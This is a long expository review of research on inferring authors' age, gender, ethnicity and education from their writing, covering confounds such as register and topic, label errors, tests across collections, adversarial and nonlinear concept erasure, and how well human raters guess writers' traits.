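People write differently depending on the task, even when the topic is fixed. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, analysed data in which online workers read the first four sentences of a story and wrote two endings, one that fitted and one that didn't. A simple classifier that saw only a single ending identified which kind it was 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fitting endings were slightly longer and had more pronouns. Since each worker wrote both kinds, differences between people can't explain the result. Some of the difference is in content, though, because the misfitting endings used more negative words such as "hates".

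Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, goes further and argues that register is the main reason authors can be told apart. He starts from the fact that counts of function words such as "the" and "to" separate authors well, though nobody has a good explanation why. The common explanation that writers choose these words unconsciously is inadequate, because columnists reread and edit their work, and an unconscious habit needn't be unique to one writer.

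Many forensic linguists say that each person has a slightly different dialect. Grieve replies that dialect research compares alternatives that mean the same thing, such as "trunk" and "boot". A linguist measures how often someone says "boot" out of all the times they refer to that part of a car. "The" and "of" have no such alternatives, so dialect theory gives no reason to count them. Register theory does, because people telling a story need past-tense verbs and words like "he" and "she" whatever their background.

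To test this, Grieve compared 130 *Daily Telegraph* columns by William Hague, a former leader of Britain's Conservative Party, with 130 by Charles Moore, a former editor of the paper. Both men wrote about politics from a conservative standpoint. Both are white and, by Grieve's description, upper-class. They were born five years apart and studied humanities at Oxford or Cambridge. Grieve counted the 50 most common function words and looked for the combination of counts that varied most across the columns, without using the authors' names. On that combination, 94.6% of Hague's columns scored on one side of zero and 91.5% of Moore's on the other.

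He then repeated the analysis with 66 grammatical features from research on registers. The split was similar, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.90 (negative only because the scales ran in opposite directions). The grammatical features also make the split easy to interpret. Moore tells more stories, with past-tense verbs, "he" and "she", and reports of what people said. Hague argues more, with "will", "would" and long noun phrases. Moore also used "which" to introduce a certain kind of clause far more often than Hague, and this difference did look like dialect to Grieve.

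Two people of almost the same age, ethnicity and education can write in measurably different ways, so a difference in function words is weak evidence that two writers differ in any of those traits. Grieve compared two men with the same background, which left dialect very little to explain, so the comparison can't show that register matters more than background in general. He says the hypothesis needs more research.

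Gracheva (2023), in *Linguistic Variation Across Texts*, compared how much grammar varies with register, age and gender. She analysed texts by 112 people in seven registers, including interviews, emails, essays, text messages and business memos. She reduced their grammar to four scales, one of which runs from conversational to information-dense language. Register accounted for 76% to 79% of the variation on three scales and 38% on the fourth, while age and gender each accounted for 0.1% or less on every scale.

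The result for gender is striking, but we can learn little from the result for age because everyone was between 19 and 23. Her scales also measure only broad patterns of grammar, so they could miss a few words that men and women use differently.

They miss a lot about individuals. The author's identity accounted for at most 1% of the variation, but individual style is quite recognisable by other means. Zhu and Jurgens (2021), in *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary*, trained a neural network to decide whether the same person had written two short texts. It was right 82.9% of the time on Amazon reviews, where half the pairs came from different kinds of product, and 73.0% on Reddit posts from different forums, where guessing would give 50%. People therefore keep some habits when the subject changes. The Amazon pairs were all reviews, however, and recognising an author across genres is harder. *When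 Writing Style Drifts* (2026) reports F1 scores of only 0.67 to 0.68 on this task across genres. If half the pairs were by the same author, a system could score about 0.67 by always answering "same author".

For profiling, the worst case is a collection in which register and trait coincide. If someone compared the text messages of 19-year-olds with the business memos of 23-year-olds, a classifier would separate them easily, but almost everything it learned would be about the difference between text messages and memos, not age. Ordinary collections probably contain a milder version of this problem. Lee points out that formal writing and older authors often go together in natural data. A classifier trained on such data will learn to associate formal writing with older authors, and can then overestimate the age of a teenager writing an exam answer.

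### Who ends up in the data

Welch and colleagues searched Reddit comments for statements such as "I am 34 years old". Out of 13.2 million accounts, they found two or more of a person's age, gender, religion and location for about 62,000, or one in 200. They found all four for 354. They warn that such a sample favours people willing to disclose these details. It probably also favours certain subjects, since people tend to mention their age when it bears on what they're asking, such as whether it's too late to retrain as a nurse. A classifier trained on these users may partly learn what people of each age ask for advice about.

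Correlations can also vary by platform. Chen and colleagues cite research in which women wrote longer text messages than men, a difference that doesn't seem to hold for blog posts.

Selection can even create a correlation that doesn't exist in the general population. Suppose a professional forum admits anyone with a degree or ten years' experience, and that in the general population half the people have a degree, half have the experience, and the two are independent. Every member without a degree has ten years' experience, because they couldn't have joined otherwise, but only half of the members with a degree do. Phrases that experienced people tend to use, such as "when I started out", would therefore be more common among members without degrees.

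### Wrong labels

When Welch and colleagues checked their automatic labels by hand for 100 users, the labels were correct for 96% of ages, 94% of genders and 78% of religions. Religion is harder to label because people mention it in many ways. The search pattern would also match a man named Christian introducing himself.

Random mistakes in labels make real correlations look weaker. If 80% of one group and 20% of another use a word, and 22% of the labels in each group are wrong at random, the measured rates become about 67% and 33%. The gap shrinks from 60 points to 34, but the first group still has the higher rate.

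Systematic labeling mistakes are worse because they add correlations that weren't there. PAN's 2013 data included adults posing as minors, and Chen and colleagues removed those posts before training. If the labels had recorded the claimed ages, a classifier would have learned how adults imagine 14-year-olds write. Inferring education labels from occupation has a similar effect, because a classifier learns to treat words about someone's job as signs of schooling.

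### Traits that travel together

A classifier trained to predict one trait often learns signs of another trait correlated with it. Among the 1,000 writers studied in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, those with more education tended to have higher incomes, and older people were more often married and more religious. A word that seems to indicate education may therefore indicate income, and one that seems to indicate age may indicate marital status. Age and education are especially easy to confuse when a collection includes teenagers, who haven't had time to get a degree. The word "homework" will then look like a sign of low education because young people use it.

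Gjurković and colleagues trained a gender classifier on about 25,000 Reddit users and tested it on the PANDORA users whose gender they knew. It was right 89.3% of the time, but it misclassified 14.4% of the women and 8.1% of the men. They then compared its errors with users' results on the Myers–Briggs test, a popular personality test that most personality psychologists reject. One of its scales divides people into "thinking" and "feeling" types. Thinking types made up 64% of the women the classifier got wrong and 47% of those it got right. Among men, they made up 29% of those it got wrong and 61% of those it got right. The classifier also misclassified younger women slightly more often. It was therefore partly detecting personality, and it more often misclassified people whose personality was less typical of their gender.

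### Chance

Among enough words, some will correlate with a trait by chance. In an example from Bell and Wang, air quality seems to follow the phases of the moon in one set of measurements, but the pattern disappears in a new sample.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If they test 10,000 words that have no connection with age, they should expect about 500 to appear significant. Gracheva ran 56 tests to see whether age and gender predicted language within each register. If the tests were independent and there were no real differences, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁶, or 94%, so she used a stricter threshold. The simplest way to set one is to divide 5% by the number of tests, which gives about 0.09% here.

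Rare words are particularly prone to misleading correlations. Suppose half the writers in a collection are younger and half are older, and exactly three of them use a certain word. If the word has nothing to do with age, the probability that all three are older is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. Among 1,000 such words, about 125 will appear only in texts by older writers and another 125 only in texts by younger ones. A rule that drops words found in fewer than three texts, like the one Emmery and colleagues used on Reddit posts, would keep all of them. Penalizing large weights helps, and so does having many more writers than words, but that is often impossible for education and ethnicity because so few datasets record them.

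### Four kinds of misleading correlation

Some of these correlations are artefacts of the dataset. One is the link between "Hardcastle" and Spanish students, which would vanish if a different class wrote about something else. Bell and Wang describe a similar problem in medicine. A program meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied partly on a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture, because both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia varied by hospital.

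Other differences are real and would appear in any new sample, but come from a confounder. Suppose that people with degrees mention skiing more often. This could be because wealthy parents can pay for both, not because studying makes people ski. The link could last for decades and help predict education, but a prediction based on it would still be wrong for a ski instructor who left school at 16. Birth year can confound age in the same way. If "lol" was typical of teenage bloggers in 2004, the reason could be that teenagers write that way, or that people born around 1990 do and still will at 60. Text collected in a single year can't distinguish these explanations.

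People can also give too much weight to a difference that is real but small. If 6% of older writers and 5% of younger writers use a word, a study with 100,000 people in each group will find the difference highly statistically significant. But by the formula for one-word rules, guessing a writer's age group from that word is right only 50.5% of the time. *Too good to be true?* found statistical links between people's language and their age, gender and personality, but predictions from the text got gender right only 70% of the time.

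Classifiers can exaggerate small differences by counting the same evidence more than once. Naive Bayes, a simple method that Chen and colleagues tested, treats each word as independent evidence. If "homework", "exam", "teacher", "grade" and "class" each favour a teenager by 3 to 1, naive Bayes multiplies the odds for a text with all five to get 243 to 1. But people who use one of these words tend to use the others, so the true odds may not be much better than 3 to 1. On the blogs, naive Bayes got the age group right 53% of the time, compared with 69% for logistic regression, which sets the weights of all the words together. People also exaggerate real differences when they guess a stranger's traits.

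The remaining kind is a real difference produced by social conditions, such as unequal schooling. Suppose 60% of children in one ethnic group and 20% in another go to badly funded schools. As adults, half the pupils from those schools make a certain punctuation error, compared with a tenth of the pupils from other schools, regardless of ethnicity. Then 34% of the first group make the error (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1), compared with 18% of the second, even though the two groups have the same error rate among people who went to the same kind of school.

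### Why training treats them alike

Training cannot distinguish these cases. Logistic regression updates its weights using only the label, the predicted probability and the value of the feature, none of which shows why a writer used a word. If 80% of younger writers and 20% of older writers use each of four words, each for a different reason (an assignment, a confounder, a passing fashion or the school system), four one-word classifiers will learn identical weights.

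Bell and Wang give a more general reason. Infinitely many functions fit any fixed set of training examples, and developers have little control over which one the training finds. Researchers normally look for causes by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes with it, but they can't do this with a collection of old posts. Testing on held-out posts from the same collection doesn't help, because they contain the same accidental correlations. Testing on a different collection exposes many artefacts, but a difference that comes from unequal schooling will usually appear there too, at least if both collections come from the same country and period.

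The correlation between group and punctuation errors isn't spurious in the statistical sense either. Skiing and having a degree are spuriously linked because having wealthy parents affects each separately. In the punctuation example, belonging to the group affects which school a child attends, and the school affects how the child learns to write, so the group affects the errors through schooling. The correlation also passes the test for causal correlations that Bell and Wang describe, because it responds to intervention. If both groups went to equally good schools, the gap in errors would close.

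Someone who sees the error among the features that predict ethnicity, and learns that the result holds up on new data, may wrongly conclude that members of the group are careless writers. The data support only the narrower claim that more of them went to schools that taught punctuation badly. A classifier that uses the error would also tend to put members of the second group who went to such schools in the first group, and would miss the 66% of the first group who don't make the error.

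Chen and colleagues warn that people can easily mistake a model's biases for general differences between men and women or between age groups, and so reinforce stereotypes. They also cite the linguist Deborah Cameron, who has long criticised using gender to explain how people talk. In her view, gender itself needs explaining, because people construct it in social settings. Ethnicity and education raise the same difficulty. When a classifier finds that a group writes in a certain way, the cause may be schools, jobs or migration, and the text alone rarely shows which.

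## Testing whether a correlation holds elsewhere, and removing misleading signals

The simplest way to test whether a classifier's correlations hold elsewhere is to run it on writing that someone else gathered from another site. Chen and colleagues did this for age and gender, and investigated why the scores fell.

### Swapping the test sets

They used the 2004 blog corpus and the English data from PAN's 2013 contest, which consists of shorter, conversational social media posts. They joined each author's posts into one text and kept equal numbers of men and women. The training sets had about 76,000 PAN authors and 4,200 bloggers, though each blogger had written about ten times as much.

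Chen and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier. Four work from word counts: logistic regression, naive Bayes, a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) and a random forest (many decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote). The other three, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, are neural networks already trained on large amounts of general text. They tested each classifier on new authors from the collection it was trained on, then on authors from the other collection. The table shows the best classifier of each type.

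| Test authors | Always guessing the commonest group | Logistic regression: same collection | Logistic regression: other collection | RoBERTa: same collection | RoBERTa: other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, blogs | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Gender, PAN posts | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Age, blogs | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Age, PAN posts | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

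RoBERTa's gender accuracy on blogs fell from 0.79 to 0.69 when it was trained on PAN posts instead of blogs, so it kept about two-thirds of its advantage over random guessing. No model trained on blogs scored above 0.55 on PAN posts. Training on PAN may have transferred better because the PAN training set had more authors.

None of the seven transferred age signals to the blogs. The best scored 0.40, less than always guessing the most common group. On PAN posts, BERT scored 0.50, above the paper's baseline of 0.33, which appears to come from guessing the age group that was most common in the training data. But by the paper's counts, 57% of the PAN test authors were in the oldest group (33 to 47), so always guessing that group would have beaten every model trained on blogs.

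Some of the failure on age is probably because only 3% of the PAN training authors were teenagers, compared with 43% of the bloggers in the test. A classifier trained on the PAN data will rarely predict "teenager", so it will miss most teenage bloggers even if "homework" is an equally good sign of a teenager on both sites. Gender is the cleaner comparison because both collections were split evenly between men and women.

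Gender signals also transferred poorly when models had to guess the gender of the person being spoken to. *Recipient Profiling* (Bórquez, Keller and colleagues, 2024) trained models for this task on phone calls, film scripts or journalists' questions to tennis players. Most scored 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, when tested on one of the other two sources.

### Style that changes sides

Chen and colleagues then tested whether men's and women's styles differed in the same ways in both collections. They measured 46 features of each text, such as syllables per word, the share of adjectives and the amount of emotional language, and checked which ones predicted gender after accounting for age. Of the grammatical features, only auxiliary verbs and names of people, places and products predicted gender in both collections. Adjectives did so only in the PAN posts, and subordinate conjunctions only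 on blogs. Longer words and harder sentences were associated with male authors only on blogs.

A feature can fail to reach significance just because the sample is small, and there were far fewer bloggers. Sample size can't explain the differences between English and Spanish, because the two PAN training sets had almost exactly the same number of authors. Women used more adjectives in English, and men used more in Spanish. Adverbs were associated with women in Spanish and with neither gender in English. Concluding from the English results alone that women write more descriptively would have been wrong for the Spanish posts.

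To study errors caused by topic, Chen and colleagues sorted the English PAN posts into 100 topics and counted RoBERTa's mistakes in the most common ones. RoBERTa was more likely to misclassify men who wrote about shoes, handbags or furniture, and women who wrote about games. It also tended to classify writers as women in general, misclassifying 48% of the men in this data and 34% of the women, so it would have misclassified some of the men who wrote about shoes whatever their topic. The errors on women who wrote about games are stronger evidence that topic affects the predictions, because they go against this tendency.

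The study does not cover ethnicity or education, and it includes only two languages, two genders and three age groups with gaps between them. It predates today's language models and did not include the large models of its own time. A model that profiles people from a prompt has no single training collection to swap, so researchers would have to compare its scores on several collections. They would also need to know how hard each collection is, as a PAN contest had already shown.

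### A contest across genres

In the 2016 contest, 22 teams trained their programs on Twitter and then predicted age and gender in other kinds of writing. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*, report the results for social media posts and blogs in English and Spanish, and for student reviews in Dutch. There were five age brackets. The organisers' baseline guessed at random, which makes most entries look good. Their counts of authors allow a tougher comparison with someone who always picks the commonest bracket:

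| Age test | Authors | Best team | Median team | Always the commonest bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English social media | 348 | 38.8% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| English blogs | 78 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| Spanish social media | 64 | 35.9% | 28.9% | 31.3% |
| Spanish blogs | 56 | 51.8% | 44.6% | 46.4% |

After training on Twitter, the median team among those that entered both tests in a language predicted age no better than always guessing the most common bracket. Teams did no better at predicting gender in Dutch reviews, where the best reached 61.8% accuracy and 13 of 18 scored below the random baseline of 53%.

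The best teams did surprisingly well on English blogs, with 59.0% on age and 75.6% on gender. The best results in 2014, when teams had trained and tested on Twitter, were 50.7% and 73.4%. Part of the improvement may be luck, since each of the 78 bloggers counts for 1.3 percentage points and the figures are the best of 21 entries. The organisers had also found both the bloggers and the Twitter users through LinkedIn, often estimating their ages from when they started a degree, so the two groups may have been similar kinds of people.

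A low score on new data is hard to interpret without a comparison, as the social media results show. The best English score for age was 38.8%, but teams that had trained on social media in 2014 got no more than 36.5% on the same test authors, so the posts were hard whatever the training data. In Spanish, the best score fell from 48.9% to 35.9%, which suggests that changing genre did lower accuracy.

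### When the right answer is missing

A test can also miss a problem because it is easier than the real task. Moderators who suspect that a banned user has returned under another name can compare the new account's writing with that of several candidates. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)Fair Mistakes on Social Media*, checked whether mistakes in this matching fall more on some groups than others. They collected comments from Reddit users who had given their gender, birth year or native language. They trained a logistic regression on about 5,000 words of older comments from each of 4, 8 or 16 candidates, then used it to predict who wrote ten newer comments.

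They found no demographic pattern as long as the true author was among the candidates. Accuracy was roughly 80% to 90% with four candidates and 70% with sixteen, whatever the mix of people. Texts by men and women, by people born around 1970 and around 2000, and by native and non-native speakers of English were about equally likely to be attributed to the wrong person.

Then they removed the true author from the candidates, so that every answer had to be wrong. The classifier tended to choose someone from the true author's group. It attributed both men's and women's comments more often to someone of the same gender than to someone of the other. The same happened with generations, clearly with sixteen candidates but hardly at all with four. Among non-native speakers, the tendency was strongest when they all shared a first language.

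The pattern was absent before because, when the true author was among the candidates, the classifier mostly went wrong on comments that were unusual for their writer, such as an angry post by someone who is normally formal. With the true author removed, it had to find the closest match for ordinary comments too. Moderators' situation is much closer to this second test, since they rarely know that the culprit is on their list. If the culprit is a young woman who isn't on the list, the person they wrongly accuse is more likely to be another young woman.

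Wyss and Overdorf needed at least 6,280 words per person, so they studied only prolific users, and they had no data on ethnicity or education. People of one generation may also post in the same forums, so some of the effect could come from shared topics.

### Changing less at a time

A new collection differs from the old one in topic, register, period and the people in it, so a lower score doesn't show which of these factors mattered. Other tests change fewer of them at once.

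In a topic-balanced test set, each group writes about each topic equally often. Suppose 80 of 100 younger writers mention college, but only 20 of 100 older writers do. A researcher could balance the set by keeping 20 writers from each group who mention college and 20 from each who don't. A rule that labels writers as younger if they mention college and older if they don't would then be right for 50% of the 80 remaining writers. If a full classifier still scores 65% on them, it must be using something besides that word. However, balancing discards 120 writers, and the score no longer describes performance on ordinary writing, where topics and groups are correlated. Balancing also covers only the topics that someone thought to list.

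A held-out community is a forum, or an essay question, that contributed nothing to training. *Topics to Avoid*, by Kumar, Wintner and colleagues, includes two such tests for native language. In one, they trained a neural network on posts from Reddit forums about Europe to identify a writer's native language from ten options. It scored 52.5% on new posts from those forums and 25.7% on posts from unrelated ones, compared with 10% for guessing. The words most typical of Swedish speakers in the training data included "sweden", "stockholm" and "malmo", which are less useful in a forum about something else.

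The other test used English essays by applicants to American universities, who had eleven native languages and wrote on eight essay questions. When Kumar and colleagues left out one question at a time, accuracy fell only from 62.0% to 58.3%. These writers were less fluent than the Reddit users, so their English probably showed traces of their first language whatever the question. Testing on a held-out community gives a realistic idea of how a classifier will do only on communities that differ about as much from the training data.

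The most precise test is to edit one part of a text and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose someone changes "homework" to "paperwork" in the 45-year-old mother's post from the earlier example. The invented classifier's probability that she is under 25 falls from 0.69 to 0.40, and only the edit can have caused the drop. Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test on a large scale, replacing the 20 words most strongly linked to each language with a blank marker in the test posts. Accuracy in the European forums fell from 52.5% to 32.8%.

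Editing a text shows which words a classifier relies on, but not whether those words are good signs of age or nationality. It can also exaggerate that reliance, because a text full of blanks is unlike anything in the training data. When Kumar and colleagues also blanked out the same words in the training posts, the retrained network scored 38.7%, so about six points of the fall came from the network not having learned to classify posts without them.

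### Taking topic out of a profiler

This blanking out, called masking, is also the simplest way to remove a misleading signal, but someone has to decide which words to mask. A short list leaves other misleading topic words in place, while a long one removes useful evidence. Masking 200 words per language instead of 20 lowered the retrained network's score from 38.7% to 34.7% in the European forums and from 21.9% to 20.8% elsewhere.

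Adversarial training aims to remove topic signals without needing a list of words to delete. It uses three networks: an encoder that turns each text into a list of numbers, a classifier that predicts the trait from those numbers, and an adversary that predicts the topic from the same numbers. The encoder is trained to make the classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate. If the adversary can't predict the topic from the numbers, the hope is that the classifier can't be using it either.

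This normally requires a topic label for each text, and Kumar and colleagues had none. They call such an unlabelled confounder latent, and they estimated it from the words. For each word and language they computed a log-odds score, which is high if speakers of that language used the word unusually often. For a text with words w₁ to wₙ, the topic score for language y is then

t(y) ∝ q(w₁|y) × q(w₂|y) × … × q(wₙ|y)

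where q(w|y) is the log-odds score, squashed to lie between 0 and 1 by the same function that logistic regression uses and rescaled so that the values for each language add up to 1. The symbol ∝ means that the ten results are also rescaled to add up to 1. A post full of "warsaw" and "tusk" gets nearly all its topic score on Polish, whoever wrote it.

Training then goes like this:

1. Train the encoder and classifier to predict native language as usual. At this point the numbers are full of topic.
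2. Freeze the encoder, and train an adversary to predict the ten topic scores from its numbers.
3. Freeze the adversary. Train the encoder and classifier to get the language right while pushing the adversary's output towards 10% for every language, which is what it should produce if it knows nothing.
4. Go back to step 2 with a new adversary. In later rounds, each training step uses one adversary picked at random from all those trained so far.

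The method uses a collection of old adversaries because a single one didn't work. The single adversary would give the uninformative 10% answers at the end of step 3, then predict the topic accurately again as soon as it was trained further. The encoder had kept the topic information in a different form. Training the encoder against many adversaries at once makes this harder.

| Method | Essays, same questions | Essays, held-out question | Reddit, European forums | Reddit, other forums |
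|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Only function words, grammar and sentence length | 55.3% | 50.9% | 21.2% | 18.5% |
| 20 words per language masked | – | – | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| One adversary, trained at the same time as the encoder | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
| Several adversaries in turn | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

On the essays, the method of several adversaries worked as intended, losing almost no accuracy on familiar questions and gaining two points on new ones. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it generalises better, but their Reddit results don't support this. On unrelated forums it scored 22.9%, while the ordinary network, which had learned the place names, scored 25.7%. A Swede on a gaming forum may still mention Sweden occasionally, so a signal that is misleading in some posts can help on average.

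The method made the network less dependent on place names. Masking 20 words per language in the test posts lowered its score by 10 points in the European forums, compared with 20 for the ordinary network. In one example, a Swedish speaker's post about a war mentions Poland and contains the phrase "we would been". The ordinary network predicted Polish, while the adversarial one predicted Swedish. But "greece", "romania", "france" and "finland" were still among the words that most affected the adversarial network's predictions, so some topic information remained.

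### Hiding the trait itself

Adversarial training can also be used to try to remove information about an applicant's race or age from a system that screens loan or job applications. The system shouldn't take account of these traits, but the numbers inside it may encode them anyway. The adversary is trained to predict the trait from those numbers, and the encoder is trained to make the trait unpredictable while still doing the main task.

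Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether this works. They trained networks on tweets to predict two harmless things, whether the tweet had come with a happy or sad emoji and whether it mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that guessing any trait would be right 50% of the time. They then trained a new classifier, called a probe, to predict race, gender or age from the trained encoder's output.

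| Main task | Trait | Trained directly on the trait | Probe, no removal | Probe, after adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age (under or over 35) | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The networks had picked up all three traits without being trained to. Adversarial training removed some of this information, but in most cases it also lowered performance on the main task by two or three points. The adversary's accuracy stayed around 50% during training, which on its own suggested that the trait was gone. Yet a probe with the same architecture, trained on the same tweets, did better every time. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe recovered race 59.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% in the table.

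Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, ten made the main task impossible to learn, and no method worked for every trait. In a more realistic set, where one race had written most of the happy tweets and the other most of the sad ones, the probe's accuracy was 73.5% without removal, 60.6% after it and 58.6% with five adversaries. Rare words may be one reason removal was incomplete. The tweets that probes consistently got right contained rarer words than the others, and an adversary has little chance to act on a word that appears only a few times.

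A probe with 56% accuracy is nearly harmless when applied to one tweet, but people write many tweets. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets would be right about 89% of the time. Errors on tweets by one person aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a little information from each tweet can still add up to a good guess about the person.

The race labels are weaker evidence about ethnicity than they seem, because an earlier project estimated them from a user's location and the words in the tweet. Elazar and Goldberg kept only the high-confidence estimates. Their probes recovered something closer to African American English than to anyone's reported race.

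More recent research has tried to replace the adversary with something more reliable. One family of methods finds the directions in the encoder's numbers along which the groups differ and removes them. This prevents classifiers that only weight and add the numbers, such as logistic regression, from telling the groups apart, but it doesn't stop classifiers that use combinations of the numbers. Suppose two of the numbers always have the same sign for younger writers and opposite signs for older ones, and each is positive half the time in both groups. Logistic regression learns nothing from them, while a small neural network can classify every writer correctly.

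Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that discards some dimensions so that the whole distribution of values, not only the average, is the same for each group. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, change the numbers gradually, at each step reducing a statistical measure of dependence that is zero only if the numbers carry no information about the trait. They also found that a suitable classifier could still recover part of the trait after earlier methods were applied, including adversarial ones that retrain the whole language model. This repeats the 2018 result with newer methods and models.

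In the latest attempt, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), an encoder produces a new set of numbers, and a decoder has to rebuild the original from these numbers plus the trait. Since the decoder receives the trait separately, the new numbers don't need to contain it, and a penalty on dependence between the two pushes it out. The paper tests this on short biographies, hiding gender while trying to keep the person's profession, one of 28. When gender could be guessed about 56% of the time, roughly chance, a classifier still got the profession right about 74% of the time. At the same level of hiding, the two versions of the Obliviator method kept profession accuracy at about 56% and 61%. With numbers from a Llama language model, gender could still be guessed about 63% of the time at the comparable point.

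Simai and colleagues prove that their method removes a trait completely under ideal conditions, including that everything else in the text is independent of the trait. Biographies don't meet that condition, because some professions are mostly female and others mostly male. So no method can keep all the information about who is a nurse and also remove all the information about who is a woman. Simai and colleagues say that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", and that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection.

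### Rewriting the text

All of these methods work on numbers inside a model, so they don't hide the trait from a recruiter who reads the application. Rewriting the text could in principle hide it from both people and programs. *Style Pooling* (Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) trains a system to do this. The system has one language model for each group, such as teenagers and adults. It learns to rewrite a sentence so that the models together assign the new version a high probability and the system can still reconstruct the original from it. For example, it changes "It was so fricken hilarious" to "it was so utterly hilarious".

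Another setting penalises words that one group uses much more than the other. Each word gets a score of (highest frequency − lowest frequency) / highest frequency. A word that makes up 0.2% of teenagers' writing and 0.05% of adults' scores 0.75, and a word that both groups use equally often scores 0.

They first tested the system where they knew the right answer. They split restaurant and shop reviews into three random groups and misspelled five common words in each, so that the misspellings were the only difference between the groups. The system corrected 99.2% of the misspellings, after which a classifier could tell the groups apart with only 33.5% accuracy, about chance.

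The results on real writing were more mixed. On tweets with the dialect-based race labels that Elazar and Goldberg also used, a classifier's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 74.1%, and to 62.1% with the penalty. On blogs by teenagers and adults, it fell only from 64.7% to 64.2%, and to 59.8% with the strongest penalty. The rewritten blogs also had a less varied vocabulary, with distinct words falling from 3.2% to 1.0% of all words.

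Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspect that age was hard to hide because the classifier was using content. A teenager who writes about a chemistry test is still recognisable after the slang is removed, and removing the chemistry test would change the meaning. They also warn that if most of the training text comes from one group, a system can create a "neutral" style that hides everyone's background by making them all write like that group. Speakers of a minority dialect would lose the most.

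## What happened when people guessed writers' traits

Rewriting a text to hide the writer's age from a recruiter is useful only if recruiters can guess age from text. Several teams have tested how well people guess such traits, mostly with tweets, because the author's name and photo are easy to remove. Readers guess gender fairly well but age and education badly. They also tend to make the same mistakes, so their guesses partly reflect shared expectations about each group.

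### A guessing game

In 2013 a Dutch website called TweetGenie ran a program that guessed Twitter users' gender and age, and invited visitors to try to do better. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) analysed the results. Each player saw 20 to 40 tweets by one of 200 Dutch users, with names swapped for similar ones, and guessed the user's gender and age. The game then showed the right answer, which annotators had determined from the user's Twitter, Facebook and LinkedIn pages. Removing implausible guesses and repeat visits left 41,989 guesses, about 210 per Twitter user.

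Players who made at least seven guesses got gender right 71% of the time on average. A logistic regression that counted words scored 69% on the same users. The majority guess was right for 84% of the 200 users and wrong for the other 32. If players made their mistakes independently, a majority of 210 people who are each right 71% of the time would almost never be wrong, so most players must have misread those 32 users in the same way.

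One of them was a 16-year-old boy whose tweets included hearts and "loveyou". Of the 181 players who saw them, 77% took him for a girl. He mostly talked to female friends on Twitter, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that he had picked up their style. By the paper's counts, the word-counting program misclassified 21 of the 32 users who fooled the crowd (66%), but only 41 of the other 168 (24%).

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that between 10.5% and 16% of Dutch Twitter users don't write the way the crowd expects people of their sex to write. That is a rather bold generalisation from 200 people, 121 of them under 20. The estimate also depends on which tweets the players saw, since everyone who judged a given user saw the same ones.

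How accurately people guessed a writer's gender depended heavily on which tweets they saw. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Guntuku and Ungar (2017), in *Controlling Human Perception of Basic User Traits*, showed raters 20 tweets by each of 100 men and 100 women. When the tweets were random, single guesses were right 76.7% of the time. When a classifier chose the tweets most typical of the writer's gender, accuracy rose to 91.3%, and when it chose those most typical of the other gender, accuracy fell to 55.7%. In the last case, most guesses about the men were wrong, and raters were more confident in these wrong guesses (3.57 on a five-point scale) than in the right ones (3.24). Topic explains some of the effect, since the classifier picked tweets like one by a man about a dress he had just seen.

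### Nine raters per writer

Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, paid Americans on Amazon's crowdsourcing site two cents each time they guessed a Twitter user's age or gender from tweets. The sample was 2,607 users who had stated their gender on another public profile and 826 who had given their year of birth in a survey. Nine people judged each user, and each saw 20 tweets drawn at random from 100 of that user's tweets.

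Single guesses about gender were right 75.7% of the time, and the majority of nine was right 85.8% of the time. Always guessing "woman" would have scored 51.9%. Two raters judging the same writer agreed 70% of the time, but with two possible answers they would have agreed about half the time by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

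Observed agreement was 0.70 and chance agreement about 0.50, which gives a modest kappa of 0.40 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The raters still agreed more than their accuracy alone would predict. Two people who are each right 75.7% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, would agree on 63% of writers (0.757² + 0.243²). The majority of nine such people would be right about 96% of the time, ten points more than the real majority.

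In this experiment, accuracy rose sharply between one vote and three, a little between three and five, and hardly at all after that. Asking more people doesn't help much when they make the same mistakes. A majority vote reflects what readers generally expect of men and women, which matches the writer's stated gender about six times in seven.

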